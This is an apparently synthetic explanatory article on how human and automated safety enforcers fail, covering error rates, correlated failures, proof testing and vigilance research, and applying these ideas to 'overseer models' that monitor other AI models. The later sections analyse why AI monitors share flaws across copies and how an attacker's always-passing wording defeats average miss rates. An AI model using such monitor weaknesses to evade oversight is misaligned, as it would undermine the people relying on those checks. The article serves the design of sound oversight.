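# How human and automated safety enforcers fail differently, and what this means for AI that oversees AI

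## Safety enforcers and the ways they go wrong

A safety enforcer is a person or device that detects a breach of a safety rule and blocks, reports or penalises it. Examples include traffic officers and speed cameras, and pharmacists who question a dose and software that flags it. AI developers have added a newer kind, the overseer model, which is an AI model that judges, filters or blocks the output or actions of another AI model.

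Human and automated enforcers seem to make different mistakes, which matters to anyone choosing between them or combining them. If a safeguard fails one time in a hundred, that failure may be a nuisance or a catastrophe, depending on which case it gets wrong and what else fails with it. Decades of evidence cover officers, cameras, plant operators and hospital software. Evidence on overseer models is recent and thinner, so conclusions about them depend heavily on which of the older findings carry over.

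### Who detects and who decides

A person can enforce a rule alone, as a lifeguard does at a pool. A machine can also enforce one alone, as a microwave oven does by cutting its own power when the door opens. Or a machine can raise an alert and leave the decision to a person, as a smoke alarm does. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) for plants with major hazards, treats an operator who must answer an alarm as part of the safety system. The operator's chance of failing therefore counts towards the chance that the whole system fails.

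European law requires online platforms to make a similar division. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), they must report each moderation decision. The European Commission's reporting format, *API and Schema*, labels decisions as fully automated, partially automated or not automated. Platforms must also state in a separate field whether software detected the post. Keeping the two fields separate is useful because software may find a post that a moderator then judges unaided.

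Many plants put a person and a machine in sequence. Foord's *Human factors result in alarms and trips failing* describes the usual design, in which an alarm gives the operator a chance to correct the process and keep production going, and an automatic shutdown (a "trip") follows if the operator does nothing. Foord adds that designers often set the alarm so close to the trip that the operator has very little chance to respond. In such a plant, the operator adds little protection beyond the trip.

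### Five enforcers

A speed camera measures the speed of passing vehicles and photographs those above a set threshold. According to the US Federal Highway Administration's *Speed Safety Camera Program Planning and Operations Guide* (2023), some jurisdictions start at 11 mph over the limit, although a properly calibrated device should be accurate to within 1 mph. Staff then check that only one vehicle was in the detection zone and that the number plate is legible. Some programmes require two reviewers, while some countries issue the penalty with no human involvement. The camera replaces the officer at the roadside but cannot stop the car, so the driver doesn't learn of the breach until the letter arrives.

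An industrial interlock acts before harm occurs. HSE distinguishes interlocks, which prevent an operator or control system from taking an action that might start a hazard, from trips, which detect that a process has left its safe limits and return it to a safe state. Engineers often use one word for both, as the American Institute of Chemical Engineers does in its glossary entry *Interlock*. Larger versions have the sensors, logic unit and final element, such as a valve, that the US standards institute NIST lists in its definition *Safety Instrumented System*. A trip replaces an operator who would have had to notice a gauge and act in time, while an interlock also restrains the operator.

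Clinical alerts leave more of the decision to people. When a doctor enters a prescription, the software checks it against stored rules on doses and drug interactions, and shows a warning if something does not fit. The doctor can change the order or override the warning, so the alert assists the prescriber and the pharmacist but does not replace them. Its weakness is alarm fatigue, in which people who receive many false or unimportant alarms become less responsive to them. According to PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, clinicians override the vast majority of these warnings, including "critical" ones.

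Automated moderation on a large online platform has two stages. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), an AI model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a human reviewer. Automation therefore replaces moderators on some posts and assists them on others. This division of work is changing, and Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) sets out a shift towards "AI-first enforcement", in which people keep the most consequential decisions, such as final appeals over disabled accounts.

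An overseer model reads what another AI model has written or is about to do, such as delete a folder of files. It judges or scores this against a written rule, and ordinary software then lets the action through, blocks it or passes it to a person. This is work an employee would otherwise do by reading the transcripts or approving the commands one by one. The overseer is built like the moderation system, except that it may have learned from much the same text as the model it checks, or may even be a copy of that model.

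### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

An enforcer can get a single case wrong by letting through a real breach or danger (a miss, or false negative) or by flagging or blocking a harmless case (a false alarm, or false positive).

Suppose smoke or steam reaches the smoke detectors in a large student residence 1,000 times in a year. Ten of these events are fires, and the other 990 are toast and hot showers. The base rate, the share of all cases that are real, is therefore 1 per cent. The detectors catch 9 of the fires and miss one, and they also give 99 false alarms. A resident who hears an alarm therefore has a 9 in 108 chance, or one in twelve, that it is for a fire.

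The manager can change the threshold, the amount of smoke that sets off the alarm. A more sensitive setting might catch all 10 fires but also sound the alarm at 297 harmless events, so that only one alarm in 31 is real. A less sensitive setting causes fewer false alarms but misses more fires. Only a better detector can reduce both errors at once. The 11 mph margin on a speed camera is also a threshold. It almost rules out a ticket for a driver who kept to the limit, but drivers who exceed the limit by less than 11 mph also get no ticket.

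How far an alarm can be trusted depends as much on the base rate of fires as on the detector. If the original alarms were moved, at their original setting, to a workshop where 100 of 1,000 smoke events are fires, they would catch 90 fires and sound falsely 90 times. Half of all alarms would then be real, so people in the workshop would have far better reason to run when they heard one.

A single accuracy figure hides all this. The working alarms in the residence are right on 900 of 1,000 occasions. An alarm with a dead battery is right on 990, because it never goes off for toast, even though it misses every fire.

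Engineers have separate names for the two kinds of error a safeguard can make. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification* gives the definitions from IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems: a "dangerous" failure can stop a safeguard from acting when it should, and a "safe" failure can make it act when it need not. A shutdown valve fails dangerously if it will not close and safely if it closes for no reason, though some production is lost. These terms suit content moderation less well than they suit valves because, as Meta points out, moderation technology that is too aggressive would remove millions of posts that broke no rule.

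### Four questions that an average hides

A safety manager needs to know much more than the separate rates of misses and false alarms. An error profile includes both rates, as well as how errors cluster, how visible they are and how they change over time. Reliability engineers have long asked versions of the four questions used to build this profile.

Safety enforcers can fail randomly or systematically. A random failure comes at an unpredictable time, as when a component wears out. A systematic failure has a fixed cause and, as Lundteigen and Rausand explain, recurs whenever the triggering condition does, until someone changes the design or the procedure. For example, two gatekeepers at a building site might each miss one in a hundred visitors who arrive without a helmet. The first misses whoever walks by while she pours her coffee. The second wrongly believes that the helmet rule exempts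 surveyors, and lets them all in. Their miss rates are equal, but only the second gatekeeper's error is predictable enough for someone to learn to exploit. It could also be corrected in a five-minute conversation.

Errors are **independent** if one enforcer's mistake on a case doesn't change the chance that the next enforcer will make it too. They are **correlated** if enforcers make mistakes on the same cases more often than independence would predict. Suppose a depot sends every parcel past three scanners to look for loose batteries. If the scanners miss batteries for unrelated reasons, the next scanner will probably catch a battery that one misses. If all three run the same software, and the software mistakes a certain foil wrapping for food, a battery in that foil passes all three. For that parcel, three scanners give no more protection than one. Statisticians express this loss as an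 effective number of votes, which is the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as the correlated panel.

In a common-cause failure, one shared fault disables several safeguards. For instance, a power cut would stop all three scanners. Lundteigen and Rausand link these failures to systematic faults, since a fault that designers have copied into every channel will make every channel fail under the same trigger. Adding more units of the same design therefore helps mainly against random failures. To guard against shared failures, HSE recommends diversity, meaning different technology, manufacturers or software, along with separate power supplies and maintenance.

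**Visible and silent failures.** Suppose the water monitor at a swimming pool breaks. If the display goes blank, the attendant closes the pool. If it freezes at its last good reading, the attendant may copy that number into the log for a month. The frozen display is a silent failure, a fault that produces no signal, so the enforcer seems to work. Such a fault stays hidden until a real danger arrives or someone runs a proof test, which deliberately triggers a safeguard to see whether it responds. Here the attendant could test the monitor by dipping its sensor into a jar of bad water. HSE notes that when a system has little ability to diagnose itself, its reliability depends critically on how often people run such tests. People can also fail silently, since a daydreaming guard is harder to notice than an absent one.

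An enforcer's accuracy can drift, meaning that it gradually declines as the device, the rules or the cases change. Suppose a school installs a filter that blocks messages offering drugs, and in September it misses 5 per cent of them. Pupils coin new names for the drugs, nobody updates the filter, and by June it misses 45 per cent. An annual average of about 25 per cent would hide this change. People drift too, sometimes because of the machines they work with. Each false alarm adds to alarm fatigue, while each correct result adds to automation complacency, in which people check a machine less because it usually works.

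### A hypothesis about people and machines

A common claim is that human errors are frequent and independent, while machine errors are rare but happen together. This is plausible because a hundred inspectors have bad nights at different times, whereas a hundred copies of a program have the same bug. If the claim is right, replacing people with machines lowers the number of errors but raises the chance that many happen at once.

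Design practice supports the claim that automatic systems fail less often than people. HSE has engineers assume that an operator will fail to act correctly on one demand in ten, or at best one in a hundred if the plant takes exceptional care over alarms and training. For an automatic system of the highest integrity, the lowest rate it allows them to claim is one dangerous failure in a billion hours. These are planning figures in different units, so they don't measure how much more reliable the automatic system is. The figure for automatic systems may also be too optimistic. Lundteigen and Rausand report that failure rates in operation are often higher than manufacturers suggest, because manufacturers count mainly random hardware faults and can argue that they have prevented the systematic ones. The low failure rates claimed for machines may therefore leave out the systematic faults that would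 make them fail together.

People may not fail separately either. Those who share a faulty procedure or the same poor training will make the same mistake, and Foord observes that a decision by managers can remove several layers of protection at once. Machines also have many random faults that affect one unit but not the one next to it.

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue for nearly the opposite of the hypothesis. They say that human mistakes cluster at the edges of a person's knowledge and increase with fatigue, while large language models (AI systems that produce text) make mistakes at seemingly random points and with full confidence. But their essay is about how a single person's or model's errors are spread across subjects, while the hypothesis is about whether several enforcers fail on the same case. A model's errors could look scattered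 to anyone who reads its answers and still recur on the same cases in every copy of the model. The point about confidence is harder to dismiss, because a wrong verdict given with no sign of doubt is close to a silent failure.

The claim is a hypothesis, and it could be wrong in three ways. Machines may err as often as people on the same task, different people may miss the same cases, or different machines may give different enough results to correct one another's errors.

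### Why fair comparisons are rare

Calculating an enforcer's miss rate requires the number of real breaches, but its own records contain only those it noticed. The Federal Highway Administration therefore warns planners that past speeding tickets may not fully show where people speed. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* holds 3.8 billion moderation decisions from a six-month window, 43 per cent of them fully automated, but it cannot yield a miss rate because a harmful post that nobody noticed leaves no entry. Hospital records are hard to interpret for a different reason, which is that a doctor who overrides an alert may be missing a danger or correctly dismissing a false alarm. The US evidence review *Making Healthcare Safer IV* found that whether an override is appropriate depends largely on the type of alert.

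People and machines also seldom judge the same cases. Meta's *How technology detects violations* explains that most removals are automatic and that software sends other possible violations to review teams. If reviewers get the doubtful posts, they could make more errors per post than the software even if they would judge the same posts more accurately.

According to Meta's own test results from 2026, its AI systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did and cut the rate of mistakes by over 60 per cent. Meta does not state how many posts the AI systems and the people each examined, whether they were the same posts, or who decided which ones broke the rule. The AI systems may have caught more because they missed a smaller share of violations, or because they examined more posts.

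The cleaner way to compare human and automated enforcers is to give both the same cases, with answers the tester already knows. But planting enough breaches to measure a miss rate also makes breaches more common than usual, which may change how people look for them.

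## What the mathematics of error predicts

Two enforcers that make the same number of mistakes on average can need different safeguards, because one may spread its mistakes over years while the other makes them all in one week. Elementary probability shows how large this difference is and how much a safety manager gains from a second checker, a more frequent test or a person who reviews the alarms.

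### Scattered errors and batches

Suppose a city's parking wardens make a million decisions a year, and each decision has a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The expected number of errors is np, the number of decisions times the error rate, which is 1,000. The standard deviation, the typical distance from that average, is √(np(1 − p)), or about 32. In 19 years out of 20 the total will lie between about 940 and 1,060, so the city can plan how many appeals staff to hire.

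Now suppose software makes the same million decisions using one table of parking zones. In most years the table is correct and there are no errors. In one year in twenty, on average, someone loads a faulty update and 20,000 drivers get a wrong decision. The long-run average is still 1,000 errors a year, but the standard deviation is now about 4,400, and no single year is close to the average. The chance of ten years in a row without an error is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, and an auditor who reviewed such a decade would probably conclude that the software was perfect.

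The one advantage of a batch of errors is that a single correction can fix them all. Wrong parking fines are also easy to refund. But 20,000 missed dangers in a short time may overwhelm the next safeguard.

Probability applies to the bad table even though it is a systematic fault. As Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity*, nobody knows when an input that triggers the fault will next arrive, so the failures are unpredictable although the fault never changes.

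They also show how much testing a claim of reliability requires. To be 99 per cent confident that a system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000, a tester must run about 4,600 demands without a failure, because a system with exactly that failure rate would get through them all only 1 per cent of the time. For one in 10,000, the tester needs 46,000. Both figures hold only if the test cases resemble those the system will meet in use. In any good year, the parking software would handle enough cases to pass the 4,600-case test more than 200 times, but that record would not be evidence of how the software will perform after its next update.

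### Two checkers on the same case

The usual remedy for misses is a second checker. If the two miss breaches independently, at rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both miss the same breach is p₁ × p₂. If their errors are correlated, the chance is larger by an amount that statisticians call the covariance. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for two AI models that judge the same claims, and it holds for any two checkers:

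P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here r is the correlation between the two checkers' errors. It is 0 if they miss cases independently and 1 if they always miss the same cases.

Suppose one checker misses 10 per cent of breaches and another misses 5 per cent. If their errors are independent, both miss the same breach 0.5 per cent of the time. If their errors are correlated at r = 0.3, this rises to about 2.5 per cent, five times as many, even though each checker is as accurate as before.

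Often nobody knows r, but the two miss rates still limit the share of breaches that both checkers miss. That share cannot exceed the smaller of p₁ and p₂, because the pair cannot miss more breaches than the better checker misses alone. It also cannot fall below p₁ + p₂ − 1, or zero if that is negative, because the two sets of misses have to overlap only if together they exceed the total number of breaches. For miss rates of 10 and 5 per cent, the share can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 5 per cent. At 5 per cent, the less accurate checker catches none of the breaches that the better one misses. It catches about half of them at r = 0.3 and 90 per cent if the errors are independent.

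Two checkers who never communicate can still have an r well above zero, because some cases are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed this in a model of programmers who write the same program separately, and the same reasoning applies to inspectors. Suppose 90 per cent of breaches are easy to spot and 10 per cent are hard. Two inspectors in separate buildings each miss 1 per cent of the easy breaches and 41 per cent of the hard ones, or 5 per cent overall. If their errors were uncorrelated, both would miss 0.25 per cent of breaches (5 per cent of 5 per cent). But the chance that both miss is 0.01² for an easy breach and 0.41² for a hard one, so the true figure is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41², or about 1.7 per cent. This is nearly seven times as high and corresponds to an r of 0.3.

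Under this model, the chance that both fail is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance in difficulty across cases. Errors are therefore independent only if every case is equally hard. People who have never met can still find the same things hard to see, which weakens the idea that human errors are independent.

An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in the 1980s, which Littlewood and colleagues describe, supports the theory. Programmers separately wrote 27 versions of one program, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Groups of three versions that decided by majority were still about ten times as reliable on average as single versions, but some groups were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

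Correlation can also be negative. If the checkers work by different methods, and the cases hard for one are easy for the other, together they miss even less than independent checkers would. This is the best theoretical argument for pairing a person with a machine. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, apply the same formula to a doctor and a program that both look for signs of breast cancer on X-rays. They argue that a program that was good at finding the cancers doctors tend to overlook could be very useful, even if it did much worse than doctors on the rest. Only measurement can show whether the correlation for a real pair is positive or negative.

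### How much a panel is worth

The same reasoning extends to panels of judges. Suppose each of k judges makes errors with variance v, and any two judges' errors have correlation r. The variance of the panel's average error is then v(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. For m independent judges it would be v/m. Setting these equal and solving for m gives the effective number of votes:

m = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Five judges with a correlation of r = 0.3 are equivalent to 5/2.2, or about 2.3, independent judges. As the number of judges k grows, the result approaches 1/r, so even a thousand such judges would be equivalent to only about 3.3. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies the formula to AI models and finds that nine judges provide two effective votes.

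The effective number describes how precise the panel's average is, but it doesn't directly give the error rate of a majority vote. If five of the inspectors from the earlier example vote on each breach and their errors are independent, the majority misses only about 0.12 per cent of breaches. With the mixture of easy and hard breaches, the majority misses about 3.3 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for one inspector working alone. Voting removes nearly all the misses on easy breaches, but the majority still misses a third of the hard ones. If each inspector missed more than half of the hard breaches, adding inspectors would make the majority miss more of them.

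A safety manager could instead block a case whenever any one judge objects. This reduces misses further but adds false alarms. Five independent judges who each flag 5 per cent of harmless cases would together block about 23 per cent of them.

The formula also explains the parking software's record. The correlation between errors on two of its decisions in the same year is only about 0.019, but over a million decisions it makes the standard deviation nearly 140 times what it would be if the errors were independent. A year of a million decisions therefore provides about as much evidence about the long-run error rate as 53 independent decisions would.

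### Safeguards that fail silently

A shutdown valve can seize up without anyone noticing, so engineers measure its reliability by the average probability of failure on demand. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, define this as the probability that the safeguard cannot do its job, averaged over the interval between proof tests.

The chapter *Calculation of system reliability metrics* derives the standard formula for the average probability that a device has an undetected dangerous fault. Let λ be the rate of such faults and T the time between proof tests. The probability is zero just after a test, when the device works, and rises in a nearly straight line to about λT by the next test, so its average is about λT/2. With two faults per million hours and a yearly test (every 8,760 hours), λT is 0.0175 and the average is 0.0088, which means the device would fail on about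 one demand in 114.

Adding a second identical device helps a great deal if the two fail independently. The chance that both have failed after t hours is (λt)², and its average over the interval is (λT)²/3, or about 0.0001. Multiplying the two devices' separate averages slightly understates this figure, because both are most likely to be broken at the same time, late in the interval. Their failures are linked in this way only because technicians test them on the same day. Testing one device halfway between tests of the other cuts the pair's failure probability by 38 per cent, with no new equipment.

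Real devices also share faults, such as a design error or a technician making the same mistake on both. The beta factor, β, is the share of one device's dangerous faults that also affect the other. These shared faults behave like those of a single device and contribute βλT/2. The rest contribute ((1 − β)λT)²/3. If β is 10 per cent, the two terms are 0.00088 and 0.00008, for a total of about 0.001. The second device then makes the system about nine times as reliable, compared with 86 times if the devices failed independently.

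| Arrangement, with two undetected dangerous faults per million hours | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| One device, yearly test | 0.0088 |
| Two devices, yearly test, no shared faults | 0.0001 |
| Two devices, yearly test, 10% shared faults | 0.0010 |
| Three devices, yearly test, 10% shared faults | 0.0009 |
| One device, monthly test | 0.0007 |
| Two devices, monthly test, 10% shared faults | 0.00007 |

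A third device adds almost no protection, because in the simple beta model every shared fault disables all three. The chapter describes a Norwegian refinement, the PDS method, that relaxes this assumption and halves the shared part for three devices. One device tested monthly does better than two tested yearly, provided that the tests find every fault and cause none. Frequent testing reduces how long any fault, shared or not, stays hidden.

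A worked example in The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop presentation from an industry group, gives nearly the same result. For a pair of valves with 2.1 undetected dangerous faults per million hours, a yearly test and a β of 10 per cent, the probability of failure on demand is 0.00105. The standard IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four integrity levels, each ten times as demanding as the one below. The pair would reach level 3 if the valves shared no faults, but a β of 10 per cent just drops it into level 2. The 10 per cent is an assumption, and the association remarks that engineers typically use the most conservative value without properly evaluating it.

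Imperfect tests also raise the probability of failure. In the association's example, technicians close the valves and time the movement but never check for internal leaks, which account for 15 per cent of the failures. When the yearly test finds only the other 85 per cent, the pair's failure probability rises from 0.00105 to 0.0027, because an undetected leak stays in the valve until someone overhauls or replaces it.

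### Rare events and the person who reviews the alarms

The example of smoke detectors in a student residence showed that most alarms are false when real dangers are rare. Most safety enforcers look for breaches that are much rarer than one case in a hundred. Suppose software screens 100,000 emails leaving a hospital, and 100 of them, or one in 1,000, contain patient records that should not leave. The software flags 95 per cent of these and 5 per cent of the harmless emails. It raises 95 true alarms and 4,995 false ones, so only 1.9 per cent of its alarms are real.

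Better detection would hardly change this. If the software caught all 100 emails, the share of alarms that were real would rise only to 2.0 per cent. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to below 0.1 per cent.

Most organisations respond by having a person review the alarms. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) showed that the alarm threshold should then be set for the software and the person together. The common practice of choosing the threshold at which the software alone makes the best trade between misses and false alarms is therefore a mistake. The paper modelled the alarm and the operator as one detection system with two thresholds, one for the alarm to sound and one for the person to act. Both receive imperfect and partly overlapping information about the same process. The performance of the whole system depends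 heavily on how the person monitors, which in turn depends on workload.

The hospital's emails illustrate this. Say the reviewer has time to examine 1,100 alarms properly and recognises every real one among them. At the original setting there are 5,090 alarms, so she reaches about a fifth of them and finds about 21 of the 100 real emails. Now the hospital raises the threshold until the software flags only 1 per cent of harmless emails. If its scores follow the usual bell curves, it will still flag 83 of the 100 real ones. The reviewer can then examine all 1,082 alarms and find all 83, about four times as many as before, even though the software itself detects fewer leaks.

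The reviewer should also act on much weaker evidence when the software has raised an alarm than when it has not, because at the new setting the chance that an email contains patient records is about one in 13 after an alarm and about one in 6,000 after silence. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated how much a person could gain by making this adjustment perfectly. They measured the ability to tell danger from normal conditions as d′, the number of standard deviations between the average evidence in the two situations. A person and an alarm that each have a d′ of 1 can reach about 1.3 together. If the alarm has a d′ of 2 and the person 1, the pair reaches only 2.06, barely more than the alarm alone.

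Even these gains are upper limits, because Meyer and Kuchar assume that the person and the alarm have unrelated information. In practice, both often rely on the same readings. They also found that an operator who relies too much on a poor alarm, or too little on a good one, can make the pair perform worse than the better of the two would alone.

Improving the machine's average performance may not help either, if the gains come on cases where the human does almost as well without it. Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with invented but realistic figures for their X-ray program. On easy X-rays, the doctor misses 14 per cent of cancers when the program has marked them correctly and 18 per cent when it has not. On difficult X-rays, the doctor misses 40 per cent with correct marks and 90 per cent without them. Cutting the program's failures on easy X-rays tenfold lowers the pair's overall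 miss rate from 18.9 to 18.7 per cent, even though easy X-rays make up 90 per cent of the total. The same cut on difficult X-rays lowers it to 17.1 per cent.

### Where learned systems break the assumptions

The formula λT/2 applies to a device that works after each test and then has the same small chance of breaking in every hour. This is roughly true of a valve, but it describes an AI model poorly because the model's stored numbers do not wear out. If the model misjudges a certain kind of message, it has done so since its developers trained it, so the probability of that fault was never zero. Its failure rate may stay level for months and jump on the day users discover a new trick or the developer installs a new version.

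More frequent testing, which works so well for valves, therefore helps with a model only if the tests include cases that expose its flaws. Running the same 500 messages through an unchanged model every month will mostly produce the same 500 answers. *Calculation of system reliability metrics* points out that IEC 61508 quantifies only random hardware failures. A flaw in what a model has learned is a systematic fault, and identical copies of the model share it, so the beta factor for such flaws is close to 100 per cent.

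A miss rate also depends on the mix of cases. In the X-ray example, the doctor and the program miss 23.5 per cent of cancers in a trial where a fifth of the cases are difficult, but 18.9 per cent in ordinary use, where a tenth are difficult, although neither has changed. Strigini and colleagues add that doctors may also change, by becoming complacent about a program or learning to notice its failures. The average is even less useful against a deliberate attacker. If someone finds a wording that a filter always lets through, an average miss rate of 0.1 per cent can't be used to predict how many of that person's next thousand messages the filter will miss.

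The correlation r is even harder to know. Estimating it requires cases with known answers, and the formula for effective votes assumes that every pair of judges is about equally correlated. A single value of r also averages over all kinds of breach. Suppose two overseer models each miss 5 per cent of ordinary breaches, independently, but both always miss one rare kind that makes up 1 per cent of breaches. Their overall correlation is about 0.16, which looks low, but the second overseer adds no protection against the rare kind. A test with 200 randomly chosen breaches has a 13 per cent chance of including none of that kind, and the two overseers would then probably look independent.

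## Experiments on people who watch for rare events and work with alarms

The formula for two checkers needs a miss rate for each. Psychologists have measured such rates in people since the 1940s, mostly by asking volunteers to watch for something that seldom happens. A person's miss rate depends heavily on how long the watch lasts, how rare the danger is and what help a machine gives. People on the same shift usually share all these conditions, which is a reason to doubt that their errors are independent.

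### Detection falls during a long watch

In the Second World War, Allied aircrews over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for German U-boats, and missed more blips the longer they watched. According to *Workload Transition*, a book from the US National Academies Press, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. In his Clock Test, a pointer moved round a dial in equal steps, and volunteers had to report an occasional double step.

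Mackworth's first results, published in 1948, showed that volunteers detected fewer signals after the first half hour, according to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of such research. A telephone call, a half-hour break or news of how they were doing could restore their performance, but urging them to pay attention had no effect. The review reproduces results from three other laboratories. In one, detection fell from about 85 to 75 per cent, and in the other two it fell from around 70 to just over 50 per cent within two hours. Signals came about 30 times an hour in all three, far more often than most real dangers occur.

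Psychologists still disagree about why volunteers miss more signals over time. Volunteers may become worse at telling signals from background (a lower d′), or they may want stronger evidence before they report anything (a higher threshold), which also reduces false alarms. In the 1960s, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that only the threshold rose, while Jane Mackworth and Martin Taylor found a clear fall in d′ among people who watched a clock hand for brief pauses. In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 42 later studies and found that d′ fell in most of the conditions tested, with a fairly large average effect of 0.73.

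Thomson, Besner and Smilek objected in 2016 that volunteers in short, easy tests make almost no false alarms from the start. The false alarm rate can hardly fall further when volunteers raise their threshold for responding, so the higher threshold looks like worse perception. In their own experiment, volunteers looked for the names of four-legged animals in a stream of words, and some streams also contained the names of other animals as lures. When the researchers compared only the responses to targets and lures, the threshold had risen but sensitivity (d′) had not fallen.

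A third explanation is that people stop paying attention for a while. In 2021, McCarley and Yamani found evidence for all three causes. In 2022, Román-Caballero and colleagues applied the same method to a larger data set and found evidence of lapses in attention where the earlier study had seemed to show a loss of perception.

These causes call for different remedies. Someone who daydreams for two minutes misses every signal in that time, faint or obvious, and a colleague who daydreams at other times can cover for her. But if both colleagues have raised their thresholds, they will tend to miss the same faint signals. Such a shift is likely to be common, because it partly reflects learning. Craig concluded from 30 published studies that volunteers first report more signals than there are, then cut back until their reports are about as frequent as real signals.

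### Rare targets

A baggage screener or radiologist has more time to spot a target than a radar operator does. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that volunteers in vigilance tests look for signals that soon vanish, while a medical image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. For screeners and radiologists, rare targets might therefore be no harder to find than common ones.

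In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner used an artificial baggage-screening task to test whether people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports their main result, that volunteers missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Psychologists call this increase the low-prevalence effect.

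Misses may rise much further when targets are rarer still. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) describes a close relationship between how often a target appears and how often people find it, based on data from a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 per cent of items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. The rare items were not the same as the common ones, so some of the gap might reflect differences in how hard they were to see.

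The usual explanation is that people who miss rare targets can see them as well as before but have raised their threshold for reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, the threshold rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while d′, a measure of how well people distinguish targets from non-targets, showed no reliable change. The true shift is probably smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts, which suggests that weaker results went unpublished.

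A higher threshold can even reduce the total number of mistakes. Suppose 10,000 bags pass a screener and 100 contain a weapon. With a d′ of 2.5 and a low threshold, she misses 10 weapons and stops about 1,100 harmless bags. With the same d′ and a higher threshold, she misses 30 weapons but stops only about 240 harmless bags. Her total errors fall from about 1,110 to about 270, but passengers would surely prefer the lower threshold because it misses fewer weapons.

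"Threshold" here covers both deciding what counts as a weapon and deciding when to stop looking. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look directly at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. A searcher who stops before looking at a knife misses it without ever judging whether it is a weapon. Habit may also contribute to misses. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains that people who nearly always press the "nothing there" button come to press it too quickly.

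Training does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which radiologists and US airport screeners showed it, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. They found a larger shift in thresholds when researchers told volunteers after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. In an experiment with road hazards, the effect appeared only when drivers received feedback. Professional screeners seldom get immediate feedback, so laboratory results may exaggerate how far their thresholds shift.

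Remedies have had limited success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only one helped people detect more of the rare targets. It placed short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, between longer periods without feedback. This also increased false alarms, as a lower threshold for reporting a target would. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports an experiment in which planting extra test cases was no better than having two people read each image.

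### Watching a machine that usually works

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that having a machine watch for rare events often moves the problem elsewhere. Engineers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then ask the same people to supervise the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge cited vigilance research to argue that after about half an hour, even a motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens. If an alarm does the watching, someone must still notice when the alarm breaks, and operators don't keep checking equipment that has worked well for a long time. They also lose the skills they would need to take over.

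*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that people can become complacent about checking automation. Forty volunteers flew a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft for system faults. They had to catch any faults the routine missed. The share of faults it detected stayed constant for some volunteers, either high or low, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for the rest. After about 20 minutes, volunteers with the constant routine caught far fewer of its misses than those with the variable one.

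This is automation complacency, but its cause differed somewhat from the one Bainbridge proposed. Boredom alone can't explain the result, because volunteers whose only task was monitoring detected faults very efficiently however reliable the routine was. Those with other tasks paid less attention to the part the machine was handling, but they watched it more closely when the machine's performance varied. A half-hour session is too short to show whether someone who only monitors would stay efficient for a whole shift.

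People working with a machine may overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it, or follow a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it. Psychologists call both errors automation bias. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment that measured both, and *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives the details.

Eighty students flew eight simulated flights, just over an hour in total. They steered, watched four gauges and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed points on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six.

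Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), compared with 0.18 (3 per cent) for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six, even though the correct reading was on the same screen.

Skitka reports that students with the aid did better overall than students without it. The published abstract states that students without the aid outperformed those with it, which is true of the events on which the aid failed but not overall. Subtracting the averages gives the comparison below.

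| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 on which the aid failed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
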